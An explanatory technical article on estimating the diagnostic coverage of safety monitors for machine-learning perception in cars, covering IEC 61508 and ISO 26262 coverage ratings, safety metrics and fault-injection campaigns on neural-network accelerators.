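# Estimating how many machine-learning failures a safety monitor detects when the failure modes cannot be listed

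## What a safety monitor is and what diagnostic coverage measures

A safety monitor is a separate function that observes a component and triggers a safe reaction when it classifies the component's behaviour as dangerous. Engineers have long used such functions, under names like "safety kernel" and "safety bag", with machines that can hurt people. For example, a simple monitor on a mobile factory robot compares the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the robot needs to stop. More recently, researchers have begun to build monitors for machine-learning components, whose behaviour derives from training examples instead of hand-written instructions.

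Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, measures this kind of protection by diagnostic coverage, the fraction of an element's dangerous failures, weighted by rate, that its diagnostics detect. Engineers devised this measure for hardware. Whether anyone can defend such a figure for the monitor of a learned component is a harder question, and the answer depends mostly on which failures the denominator includes.

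In a car with a forward camera, a neural network receives each image and returns a box around each pedestrian it finds, and the car's planning software brakes or steers accordingly. A monitor runs alongside the network and can apply the brakes by itself. The most important dangerous failure is a miss, in which a person stands in the car's path and the network returns no box. Detecting something that isn't there can also do harm. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on road-vehicle functions that can be hazardous even when nothing has broken, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. A monitor that can only brake cannot correct this error.

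### What monitors observe

The factory robot's rule does not work for the car. A laser can detect that something is ahead, but not whether it is a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, or a moving vehicle, for which it should only slow down a little (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). A car that stopped for everything would be of little use. Camera images contain enough information to tell the two apart, but nobody can write a rule over raw pixel values that does so, which is why the car has a neural network. The monitor therefore has to attach somewhere around the network, and different designs attach it at different points.

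A monitor can check for problems as early as the input. Some input monitors use ordinary signal processing to find noise, odd lighting or water drops on the lens. Others use an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it has learned only from normal images, it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and the monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a fixed threshold. This can catch a failing sensor or fog before the detector processes the image. But the monitor has no access to the detector, and two networks can learn different features from the same training data, so the detector may still get an image wrong even if the autoencoder rebuilds it well.

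Other monitors use the detector's internal state. Some record which artificial neurons become active on the training images and flag any new image that produces an unrecorded pattern. Others estimate the network's uncertainty. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, the monitor runs the same image through the network several times, each time with a random selection of neurons switched off, and treats widely varying answers as a warning. The network's own confidence score is a poor substitute because neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues judge that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, and that the approximations are still either too computationally demanding or too unreliable for safety-critical systems, though they add that this could soon change.

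A monitor on the output side can check the boxes against rules or physics. People do not vanish and reappear between video frames, so a flickering box is evidence of an error, as is a box whose size is implausible for its place in the image. These checks take little computation and are easy to explain, but they cannot catch the error when the network never returns a box for a pedestrian, because there is no flicker or implausible size to detect.

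An independent sensor can fill that gap. For example, the monitor might brake when a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects an upright object 25 metres ahead on a stretch of road that the network reports as empty. Ferreira and colleagues consider such cross-checks very powerful for tasks with a geometrical side and of little help for purely semantic ones. However, a cross-check can fail if one cause affects both sensors. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry standard ISO 26262, defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause. One of its examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift together, the difference stays small and the system reports nothing. Dense spray from a lorry could similarly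 impair a camera and a lidar at the same time.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they try to detect. Some look for departures from the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to operate. Others look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, or for inputs on which the particular model makes errors. Unusual inputs do not always cause errors, and errors also occur on ordinary inputs. A detector may find a pedestrian in a kind of snowfall absent from its training data and miss one on an ordinary sunny street. Some errors are also harmless, such as labelling a tree as a street lamp when this does not change how the car drives. Diagnostic coverage counts only dangerous failures, which are fewer and harder to identify than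 unusual images or wrong outputs.

### The coverage ratio

The definition is a ratio of two rates:

DC = (rate of detected dangerous failures) / (rate of all dangerous failures)

Engineers who work with IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, write λD for the rate of all dangerous failures and split it into a detected part, λDD, and an undetected part, λDU. Diagnostic coverage is the detected share, DC = λDD / λD. The undetected rate is therefore λDU = λD × (1 − DC), the form given in Schneider Electric's glossary entry *diagnostic coverage*.

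Suppose a type of chip has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation (hardware engineers call this 100 FIT) and its diagnostics detect 90 of them. Coverage is 90/100, or 90 per cent, and 10 dangerous failures per billion hours go undetected. With 99 per cent coverage, only one would. The undetected failures are the ones that endanger people, and their number depends on the chip's total failure rate as well as its coverage. A chip with 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours and 90 per cent coverage has 100 undetected failures in that time, as many as the first chip would have with no diagnostics.

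Official definitions of diagnostic coverage differ slightly. IEC 61508 defines it as the "fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failures" that automatic diagnostic tests bring about. ISO 26262, as cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, defines it as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. Both definitions mention hardware, but the second counts control as well as detection and does not use the word "dangerous". Both standards sort the resulting percentages into bands. People easily confuse the underlying ratio with three other quantities.

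Test coverage measures how much of the code the testers exercised before release, whereas diagnostic coverage measures how many failures the diagnostics catch in service. ISO defines branch coverage, one kind of test coverage, as the percentage of the branches in a program's control flow that a test executes. For a neural network, test coverage and diagnostic coverage are almost unrelated. A typical detector runs much the same instructions whatever the camera is pointing at, so a handful of images can exercise nearly every branch without showing the tester which pedestrians the network will miss.

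The false alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which the monitor intervenes. A monitor that kept the brakes on permanently would have perfect diagnostic coverage, so reports should always give both figures. Even a low false alarm rate can make a monitor unusable when dangerous failures are rare. If the detector fails dangerously in 100 of a million traffic situations, a monitor with 90 per cent coverage and a 1 per cent false alarm rate brakes correctly in 90 of them and unnecessarily in about 10,000 others. Fewer than 1 per cent of its interventions are then warranted. Developers can usually adjust the alarm threshold to increase coverage and accept more false alarms, or the reverse, so a coverage figure applies only to a particular setting.

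Detection also differs from successful intervention, because an alarm can come too late. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead when the network first misses her, and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves the monitor roughly 1.3 seconds to raise an alarm. An alarm after one second prevents the collision. If the alarm comes after 1.5 seconds, only 9 metres remain and the car hits her at about 24 km/h. The true deadline is tighter, because brakes need a moment to build up force. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's safety glossary, counts a hardware fault as detected only if a safety mechanism finds it within a prescribed time. An evaluation that scores single images does not measure this delay. If 10 of the monitor's 90 alarms arrive after the deadline, an engineer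 could report 90 per cent detection for a system that prevents at most 80 per cent of the accidents. Braking may also be the wrong reaction. Ferreira and colleagues note that an emergency stop might not be safe on a highway, and that handing control back to the driver can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast response.

### Three ways for the detector to fail

All the figures so far rely on counting failures, and how well a failure can be counted depends on its source.

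A random hardware failure arises at an unpredictable time from physical degradation or disturbance. In the pedestrian detector, a stray particle might flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights and make the box around a pedestrian disappear. Nobody can predict when this will happen to a given car, but over a large fleet such failures follow a probability distribution, so engineers can assign them a rate.

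A systematic failure follows deterministically from a flaw in specification, design, data or training and recurs under the same conditions. Suppose a bug makes the image-scaling code cut off the lowest rows of the picture whenever the camera switches to night mode. A small child close to the bumper will then be missing from the image every time. A second copy of the software would not help, because it would cut off the same rows. According to Microchip's glossary, redundancy in general does not help against systematic failures, and only a change to the design, the process or the function removes them.

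A functional insufficiency is a limitation in a system's specification or performance that makes it inadequate for some situation, even though nothing has broken and the code has no mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that was trained on summer images and is then used on people in winter clothes. If the car's network misses a person in a long hooded coat, its inability to recognise people dressed that way is the insufficiency. The coat is the triggering condition, which is the circumstance that turns the limitation into hazardous behaviour.

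The last two kinds can be hard to separate. A training set without winter coats could count as flawed data, and therefore as a systematic fault. ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read this way, but keeps them separate because the countermeasures differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it, while ISO 21448 deals with cases where the intended function is itself the hazard. The monitor may be unable to distinguish between causes, because a flipped bit, a cropped image and a winter coat can all lead to the same output, an empty list of boxes.

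For the coverage ratio, however, the difference is large. Bit flips occur at a rate that depends on physics and the chip, while coat failures occur as often as people in such coats step in front of such cars. That frequency varies with the season and the town, and the design documents don't include it.

### The missing denominator

A chip has a finite number of parts, so engineers can list the ways each part fails, assign a rate to each failure mode and mark which ones the diagnostics catch. This procedure is called failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis. The sum of the dangerous rates is the denominator of diagnostic coverage. The engineers may get some of the rates wrong, but they have a list of the failure modes to be counted.

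No such inventory exists for the pedestrian detector. Listing every way a component can depart from its specification requires a specification, and for a learned component the training data serve as one. The US National Academies conclude in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. More diligent developers could hardly correct this, since, as Dario and colleagues observe, engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot specify the operating domain well. For example, they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like in every coat, posture and light.

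A person who looks at one image can usually tell whether it shows a pedestrian and whether the network detected them, but nobody knows the total number of failures. The monitor in the earlier example detects 90 of 100 dangerous failures. For the car, those 100 are only the failures that somebody has found. If 50 more occurred that neither the monitor nor anyone else noticed, coverage is 90/150, or 60 per cent. If 800 more occurred, it is 10 per cent. The monitor's log is identical in each case, because a detected failure produces an alarm and an undetected one may leave no record, particularly if there was no collision.

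Developers can list situations instead of failures. The National Academies describe a scenario-driven method in which developers divide the operating domain into scenarios and set requirements for each. This organizes the testing, and for a warehouse robot the list may be close to complete. On public roads, developers still have to find the failures within each scenario, because a single scenario such as "pedestrian crosses at dusk" includes both the people the network detects and the people it misses. The road is also what the National Academies call an open world, in which new kinds of object keep appearing even while the car stays inside its intended conditions.

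Engineers can estimate diagnostic coverage from a fair sample of dangerous failures without listing them all, just as pollsters estimate how a country will vote without listing every voter. But the sample has to contain failures in the proportions in which they occur on the road, and someone has to find them by means other than the monitor under test. The National Academies discuss a similar problem, estimating the error rate of a novelty detector, which is a monitor that should raise an alarm at unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can hold back a set of novel examples during training and then count how many the detector catches. The estimate is valid only if the known novelties are representative of the ones still to come, and nobody can test that assumption before the system is in use.

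## How IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 assign coverage ratings to hardware diagnostics

After listing a chip's failure modes, engineers need to know what share of those failures each diagnostic detects. Measuring this for every memory test and comparator would be slow, and designers need a figure before the chip exists. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 therefore include tables that list common diagnostic techniques and rate each one low, medium or high. By convention, these ratings stand for 60, 90 and 99 per cent coverage.

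IEC 61508 has its coverage tables in Annex A of Part 2. The draft third edition from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) has separate tables for processing units, memory, internal data paths, clocks, power supplies, sensors and actuators, among others. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and has a similar set in Annex D of Part 5. The contents list from DIN Media, a German standards publisher, includes comparators, majority voters and self-tests by software. An engineer looks up the element and the technique, then enters the rating in the failure analysis.

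Both standards are under revision. Voting on the new draft of IEC 61508 Part 2 closes on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists new requirements for diagnostic functions among the draft's changes. ISO has scheduled a ballot on its draft of ISO 26262 to open on 14 October.

### Three entries and the failures behind them

The Technical University of Munich's *FMEA handout* applies one IEC 61508 entry to flash memory that stores a program. The failure modes are data or address lines stuck at 0 or 1, and crosstalk, in which a signal on one line disturbs its neighbour. The diagnostic, an 8-bit signature, is rated as medium coverage. The device computes this short number from the whole memory at start-up and again during operation, and compares it with a stored value.

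An 8-bit signature has 256 possible values. If a corrupted memory produced one of them at random, it would match the stored value once in 256 times, so the check would catch 99.6 per cent of corruptions. The check's medium rating means 90 per cent coverage, so the rating evidently does not come from this calculation alone. Real memory faults are not random. A stuck address line, for example, can corrupt many words in a regular pattern.

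Parity is a weaker check. The memory stores one extra bit with each word so that the number of ones is always even (or always odd). If a particle flips one bit, the count is wrong and the hardware raises an alarm, but if it flips two, the count is right again and the error goes undetected. Parity also doesn't detect when the memory returns an intact word from the wrong address. Battikha gives parity 60 per cent coverage in a sample analysis in *Is Engineering Best Judgement really “Best”?*.

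At the other end of the scale, two lockstep processor cores execute the same instructions, and a comparator raises an alarm when their outputs differ. This catches almost any fault that changes the output of one core, whatever its physical cause, so engineers readily agree on a high rating. The rating is valid only if no common cause failure, such as a disturbance on a shared power supply, makes both cores produce the same wrong output.

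A rating therefore applies to a technique combined with a set of assumed faults. A table in IEC 61508 lists the faults an engineer must consider for each level of claimed coverage. To claim low coverage for working memory, the engineer need only consider stuck bits and stuck address lines. A medium claim also requires considering short circuits and bits that flip without permanent damage, and a high claim adds faults such as reading several addresses at once.

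The column headings also differ. IEC 61508 gives the *maximum* coverage considered achievable with a technique, while ISO 26262 gives the *typical* coverage. An engineer who copies "high" from the IEC table without further argument is assuming that the technique reaches its maximum coverage.

ISO 26262 presents its table of coverage ratings as guidance. The table is in Annex D, which is informative, meaning that it sets no requirements. ISO (2011), the first edition of Part 5, calls the annex a starting point and asks for a proper rationale behind the claimed coverage. Engineers may also use techniques that the tables omit, "provided evidence is available to support the claimed diagnostic coverage", as Battikha quotes the annex. This clause matters for any new kind of diagnostic, including a monitor for a neural network, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

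A diagnostic can also lose its rating if it is too slow. Under the 2011 text, a fault that may occur at any moment does not count as covered if the interval between tests plus the reaction time exceeds the time the vehicle can tolerate the fault. Suppose a signature check takes ten minutes to check the memory that holds the pedestrian detector's weights, and the car can tolerate a wrong output for half a second. Then a bit that flips during the journey does not count as covered, however good the signature is.

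### Safe failure fraction and SIL

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each step up means a tenfold reduction in the rate of dangerous failures. Designers usually have to pass two numerical checks on the hardware to claim a level. One limits the rate of dangerous failures. The other uses the safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

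SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λD)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, such as a fault that stops a machine needlessly. As before, λD is the rate of all dangerous failures and λDD is the rate of detected ones.

The required safe failure fraction depends on how much redundancy the design has and how well engineers understand the element. A type A element is simple enough that they know how each part fails and how the element then behaves. If they lack that knowledge for even one part, or lack good failure data, the element is type B, as most processors are. In an analysis of two modules that relay sensor readings, made by the electronics company Pepperl+Fuchs, the modules need a fraction of at least 60 per cent for SIL 2 because they are type A and have no backup. A type B element without a backup needs 90 per cent for the same level. The standard therefore requires a higher fraction when engineers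 know less about the failure modes, but they still have to calculate it.

Diagnostics have a large effect on this calculation. Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics* notes that raising the safe failure fraction from 60 to 99 per cent can lift the claim limit for an element without redundancy from no SIL to SIL 3. For example, a processor with 100 safe and 100 dangerous failures per billion hours (100 FIT of each) and 60 per cent diagnostic coverage has a safe failure fraction of 160/200, or 80 per cent, which limits it to SIL 1. With 90 per cent coverage, the fraction rises to 95 per cent and the limit to SIL 2. With 99 per cent coverage, they rise to 99.5 per cent and SIL 3.

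But the fraction also rises when an element has more safe failures. If the same processor had 900 FIT of safe failures, 60 per cent coverage would give 960/1,000, or 96 per cent, and the limit would be SIL 2. Undetected dangerous failures would still be 40 FIT. The separate limit on dangerous failures per hour would not correct this, because for SIL 2 in continuous operation it is 1,000 FIT for the whole safety function. Even if the processor were allowed only a tenth of that, as Pepperl+Fuchs allows its modules, 40 FIT would pass.

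*Functional safety* (2015) splits the undetected failures into those that a periodic inspection can find and those that are discovered only in a real emergency. If a processor has 10 FIT of undetected dangerous failures and the inspection can find 80 per cent of them, the other 2 FIT remain undiscovered until the safety function is needed.

### The ISO 26262 metrics

ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers assign a level to each safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the car must not fail to brake for a pedestrian in its path". They then use three metrics to check the hardware that goal depends on.

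The single-point fault metric measures how well the safety mechanisms protect the hardware. Battikha defines it as one minus the residual failure rate, which the safety mechanisms miss, divided by the total failure rate of the safety-related elements. The target for ASIL D is 99 per cent. In his sample analysis, Block A has 10 per cent of the design's failure rate and 90 per cent coverage, so it leaves 1 per cent of the design's failure rate uncovered. Block B has 5 per cent of the failure rate but only 60 per cent coverage, so it leaves 2 per cent uncovered. (The published table mistakenly uses Block A's coverage in Block B's row, which understates Block B's uncovered failure rate by a factor of four.)

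The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures is an absolute rate. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) lists targets of 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. For an element with 100 FIT of dangerous failures, all of which would violate the safety goal if undetected, the three ratings give these results:

| Coverage | Undetected failures | Share of the 10 FIT target for ASIL D | Single-point fault metric of the element alone |
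| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40 FIT | 400% | 60% |
| 90% | 10 FIT | 100% | 90% |
| 99% | 1 FIT | 10% | 99% |

At 90 per cent coverage, this element leaves 10 FIT undetected, which uses the entire target and leaves nothing for the camera, the wiring or the brake electronics. In the paper's example, a supplier specifies a control unit at 3 FIT, so 7 FIT remain for the other components. The 100 FIT element fits within those 7 FIT at 99 per cent coverage, where it leaves 1 FIT undetected, but not at 90 per cent. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, 10 FIT corresponds to four undetected failures a year and 1 FIT to one every two and a half years.

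A small error in a coverage rating matters more when the rating is high. If an engineer rates coverage at 99 per cent and the true figure is 97, the rate of undetected failures is three times the stated rate. If the rating is 90 per cent and the true figure is 88, the undetected rate is only a fifth higher than stated.

All these figures assume that the diagnostic itself works. If it fails silently, the element's undetected rate rises from 1 FIT to the full 100. Analog Devices makes this point with a model of a system that passes from "diagnostic working" to "diagnostic failed" without anyone noticing, and observes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has no equivalent of the safe failure fraction for diagnostics. ISO 26262 does have one, the latent fault metric:

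LFM = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (total safety-related rate − single-point and residual rate)

A latent fault does harm only in combination with another fault, and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects it. Suppose the 100 FIT element has 99 per cent coverage from a diagnostic circuit that itself fails at 50 FIT. If nothing tests the circuit, the latent-fault metric is 1 − 50/149, or 66 per cent, below the 90 per cent target for ASIL D. If a self-test finds 45 of the 50 FIT, the metric rises to 97 per cent. Under the 2011 edition, one self-test between switching the vehicle on and switching it off is generally enough.

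### What the ratings rest on

The ratings are the judgement of committees of engineers, as the phrase "considered achievable" in the column headings suggests, and applying them takes more judgement. Battikha, who works for the chip-design software business of Siemens, points to qualifications in the standard such as "effectiveness depends..." and "higher coverage is possible...". He thinks it highly unlikely that independent engineers analysing the same design would consistently reach the same answer. He expects them to agree on lockstep cores and on memory with error-correcting codes, but not on a custom processing block that combines timers, periodic tests and parity on some of its data paths. He cites years of experience but no published comparison, and his article ends by recommending a paper on automating the analysis, so this is expert testimony from an interested party. His claim is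 still plausible, because an engineer under schedule pressure has a reason to choose the higher of two defensible ratings.

Some analyses also use the round figures as assumptions. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares designs for automated cars by assuming 99 per cent coverage for mechanisms at ASIL D, 90 per cent at ASIL B and 60 per cent for hardware with no ASIL. According to the paper, its failure rates do not necessarily reflect reality. Assuming coverage is reasonable for comparing designs, but the results are not evidence that the mechanisms achieve those percentages.

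Fault injection can replace some of this judgement with measurement. Engineers simulate the circuit, force a signal to the wrong value and record whether the diagnostic responds. According to *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020), ISO 26262 highly recommends the method for developing integrated circuits. Simulating every fault takes too long, so engineers often inject a random sample. If a diagnostic catches 990 of 1,000 sampled faults, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its coverage runs from about 98.2 to 99.5 per cent. If all the faults are equally likely, an element with 100 FIT would then have roughly 0.5 to 1.8 FIT undetected.

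The result also depends on which faults the engineers put on the list. *New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System* (2020) examined test programs for the OR1200, an open-source processor. The programs detected 96,696 of 115,137 possible stuck-at faults, about 84 per cent. The researchers then identified 5,434 faults as safe and removed them from the denominator, which raised the figure to about 88 per cent with no change to the tests. This correction is legitimate because diagnostic coverage counts only dangerous failures, but the same programs would have reached 90 per cent if the researchers had classified 7,697 faults as safe. These percentages also give every stuck-at fault they count the same weight and leave out other kinds of fault, such as short circuits between lines.

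A fixed rating may also become wrong as hardware ages. *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025) notes that the traditional measure treats failure rates as constant, and proposes one that varies with time. If an element starts with 90 FIT detected and 10 FIT undetected, and wear triples the undetected rate, coverage falls from 90 to 75 per cent even though the diagnostic works as before.

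A more basic limit is that the coverage ratings count only random hardware failures. If the pedestrian detector runs on lockstep cores with 99 per cent coverage and misses a person in a long hooded coat, both cores compute the same empty list of boxes and the comparator raises no alarm. By contrast, the *PDS method handbook 2010 edition* (2009), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a way to quantify the unavailability of industrial safety systems that also accounts for software and human failures.

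## Injecting hardware faults into neural-network inference

Engineers can inject faults into a chip that runs a neural network much as they do with any other chip, but here the fault usually does no harm. The network combines thousands of weighted values to produce a bounding box, and one slightly wrong value seldom changes the result. The coverage figure therefore depends on the few faults that do change it.

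### The steps of a campaign

A fault-injection campaign begins with a fault model, which describes how the hardware goes wrong. The most common model is a single bit flip. Engineers can flip a bit in a stored weight, which stays wrong for every image until it is reloaded, or in an activation, an intermediate result that the network recomputes for each image. They can also flip a bit in a register or in the datapath, the multipliers and adders that do the arithmetic. A permanent fault, such as a multiplier with one output wire stuck at 1, can corrupt any calculation that uses that multiplier. To simulate it, engineers need to know which of the network's multiplications the chip assigns to that unit.

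They also have to choose where to inject. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, compare the options. Exposing a finished chip to radiation is the most realistic, but it requires the chip and an irradiation facility. Simulating the circuit captures much of the hardware's detail, but it is slow and requires a detailed model of the design. Changing numbers in the running software is less accurate, but it works for any hardware, even before the chip exists. Most of the campaigns below use software, and Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) likewise mentions altering weights as a proxy for hardware faults. (Some researchers alter weights to imitate flaws in training instead, which is a different use of the method.)

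For each trial, engineers pick an image, a layer, a value in that layer and a bit in that value, usually at random. They run the network on the image without a fault to get a reference output, then run it again with a fault in the chosen bit. They call the fault masked if the output stays the same, and detected if the output changes and a diagnostic raises an alarm. The fault may also crash the program. If the output changes with no alarm and no crash, the result is silent data corruption.

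A campaign of 10,000 bit flips in the pedestrian detector might give these results:

| Outcome | Trials |
| --- | --- |
| Masked | 9,500 |
| Output changed, diagnostic raised an alarm | 360 |
| Crash | 100 |
| Silent data corruption | 40 |

The diagnostic detected 360 of 400 changed outputs, or 90 per cent. If the car also has a watchdog timer, which restarts a program that stops responding, the engineers can include the crashes and report 460 of 500, or 92 per cent. Counting the masked faults as successes too would inflate the figure to 99.6 per cent. None of these figures is diagnostic coverage in the strict sense, because some changed outputs are harmless. For example, the car still brakes if a box moves by two pixels. If 100 of the 400 changes removed a pedestrian's box and the diagnostic missed 20 of those, it detected 80 per cent of the dangerous changes.

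### How many faults to inject

As with other circuits, engineers usually have to settle for a random sample of the possible faults. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million weights, so in a 32-bit format it has 800 million possible weight flips, each of which could have a different effect on each image. To estimate what share p of N possible faults has a given effect, with a margin of error e, they need this many injections:

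n = N / [1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p))]

For 95 per cent confidence, t is 1.96. Engineers usually assume p is 0.5, because its true value is unknown in advance and 0.5 gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point and a very large N, the formula reduces to 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or 9,604 injections. The sample size depends little on the size of the network. ResNet-50 needs 9,604 injections, and a single layer with only 32,000 possible faults still needs about 7,390. A wider margin needs far fewer. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) uses a margin of 2.5 points, which requires 1,537 injections by the formula, and caps its samples at 1,550.

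This margin applies to the share of all injected faults, but coverage is a share of only the faults that do damage. If 1 per cent of flips corrupt the output, 9,604 injections produce about 96 corruptions. A diagnostic that detects 88 of them has a measured coverage of 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 84 to 96 per cent. Estimating coverage to within one percentage point, under the same cautious assumption about p, would require 9,604 corruptions and therefore about 960,000 injections.

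Researchers can reduce the number of injections by sampling more heavily where results vary most. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by 0.00000006. The effect also depends on the original value, so Bires and colleagues group the values in each layer by how much a given flip would change them. They then inject more often into groups that are common or whose effects are hard to predict. Their method needed on average 45 times fewer injections for activations and 11 times fewer for weights. On a network small enough for them to inject every activation fault on 5,000 images, its estimates were closer to the true rates than those of earlier sampling methods. Bires and colleagues leave open whether single bit flips are a realistic fault model.

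### Early campaigns on image classifiers

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, ran one of the first large fault-injection campaigns on accelerators, chips that carry out a network's multiplications in parallel. They lacked the chips' circuit designs, so they modified a software simulator and mapped each line of its code to the corresponding hardware component. They injected 3,000 random faults per latch (a circuit element that stores a bit between steps), one per run. The campaign covered the datapath and on-chip buffers of accelerators running four image classifiers, but not control logic, the host processor or main memory.

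A classifier ranks its labels and usually gives each a confidence score, so a bit-by-bit comparison of outputs would count trivial changes as corruption. Li and colleagues used four definitions of corruption: a different top label, a top label from outside the original top five, a change of more than 10 per cent in the top label's confidence, and a change of more than 20 per cent. The four definitions gave similar corruption rates for classifiers with 1,000 labels. The rates differed widely for a classifier with ten labels, because a new top label was usually among the original top five.

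The number format had a much larger effect. In AlexNet, one of the four classifiers, 7.19 per cent of faults changed the top label when the chip used a 32-bit format with 21 bits for the whole-number part. With 5 bits for that part, the rate was 240 times lower. Flipping a high bit can add about a million to a value that should be near zero when there are 21 whole-number bits, but at most 16 when there are 5.

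Li and colleagues converted such percentages into failure rates by multiplying three numbers: the raw fault rate per megabit of storage, the size of the component, and the share of its faults that corrupt the output. They estimated the raw rate at 20.49 FIT per megabit. Their scaled-up version of Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, had 1,344 processing units, each with a 3.52-kilobyte buffer for weights. Together, these buffers hold about 38 megabits, which gives nearly 780 FIT of raw faults. If only 1.3 per cent of those faults corrupted the output, these buffers alone would reach the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for the whole chip at ASIL D. Li and colleagues found that the unprotected accelerator could exceed this limit by orders of magnitude.

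In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) measured how many wrong bits a network tolerates before its accuracy falls, by injecting lasting errors into its stored weights at a chosen rate. With 16-bit weights, a small digit classifier tolerated about six wrong bits per million. VGG16, a much larger classifier, tolerated only four per billion, or roughly nine of its two billion bits. A few fault patterns can make the average error misleading. At one wrong bit per thousand, the digit classifier's mean error over 100 random fault patterns was 12.2 per cent, but its median was 6.8 per cent.

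Reagen and colleagues also checked their simulation against a real chip. They lowered the voltage of its weight memory until bits failed, counted the failures and measured the network's errors. The simulated error rates differed from the measured ones by 12 per cent on average. This is good evidence that random injection models low-voltage memory faults well, but the chip ran only a three-layer digit classifier and the faults affected only its weights.

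Later tools made such campaigns easy to run. TensorFI and PyTorchFI inject faults into programs written with the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch, so an engineer needs no model of the chip. BinFI reduces the work by assuming that flipping a higher bit does at least as much damage as flipping a lower one. It can then find the lowest harmful bit of a value by repeatedly halving the range, which helps a designer decide which bits to protect. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective on the 2017 work, that BinFI found 99.56 per cent of the critical bits with 99.63 per cent precision.

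### Range checks and checksums

Most harmful faults make a value very large, so a simple range check can catch many of them. Li and colleagues recorded the highest and lowest activations in each layer during fault-free runs, widened the range by 10 per cent and raised an alarm whenever a value fell outside it. In their 2017 tests, this check detected 92.08 per cent of the faults that changed the output. In their 2025 retrospective, they reported 92.5 per cent, averaged over three floating-point formats and three classifiers.

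A range check's coverage depends on the number format. A wide format makes corruption more likely, but the corrupted values are often so large that the check catches them. A narrow format leads to far fewer corruptions, but these come from smaller errors, which are harder to tell from normal values. Switching to the narrow format could therefore make the chip safer while lowering the range check's coverage.

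Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, reset outlying values to the edge of the range instead of raising an alarm. They call the method Ranger. In one of their tests, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. ISO 26262 counts control of a fault as well as detection, so the share of corruptions that Ranger prevents is comparable to coverage:

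| Networks | Corrupted outputs without Ranger | Corrupted outputs with Ranger | Share prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six image classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% | 97% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% | 98% |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% | 64% |

Under the standards' convention of 60, 90 and 99 per cent, the same technique would be rated medium on the Comma.ai network and low on Dave. Chen and colleagues trace the difference to the last step of the Dave network, which gives the angle in radians and turns small deviations into large ones. Ranger did better when they trained a version that works in degrees. An engineer therefore can't take a rating for range restriction from a table without considering the network.

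The test conditions also favoured the method. Chen and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, and they left out faults that crash the program and faults in the network's last layer. For each network, they ran 3,000 or 5,000 trials but used only ten images. Their confidence intervals account for the random choice of faults but not for the choice of images.

Even the corruption rates of unprotected networks vary greatly between studies. For the Comma.ai network in a 32-bit fixed-point format, Li and colleagues' retrospective lists a rate of 0.09 per cent, about 270 times lower than the 25 per cent in the table above. The retrospective notes that the studies it compares did not all use the same fault model or data type. Such a gap makes it unsafe to apply one campaign's rate to another.

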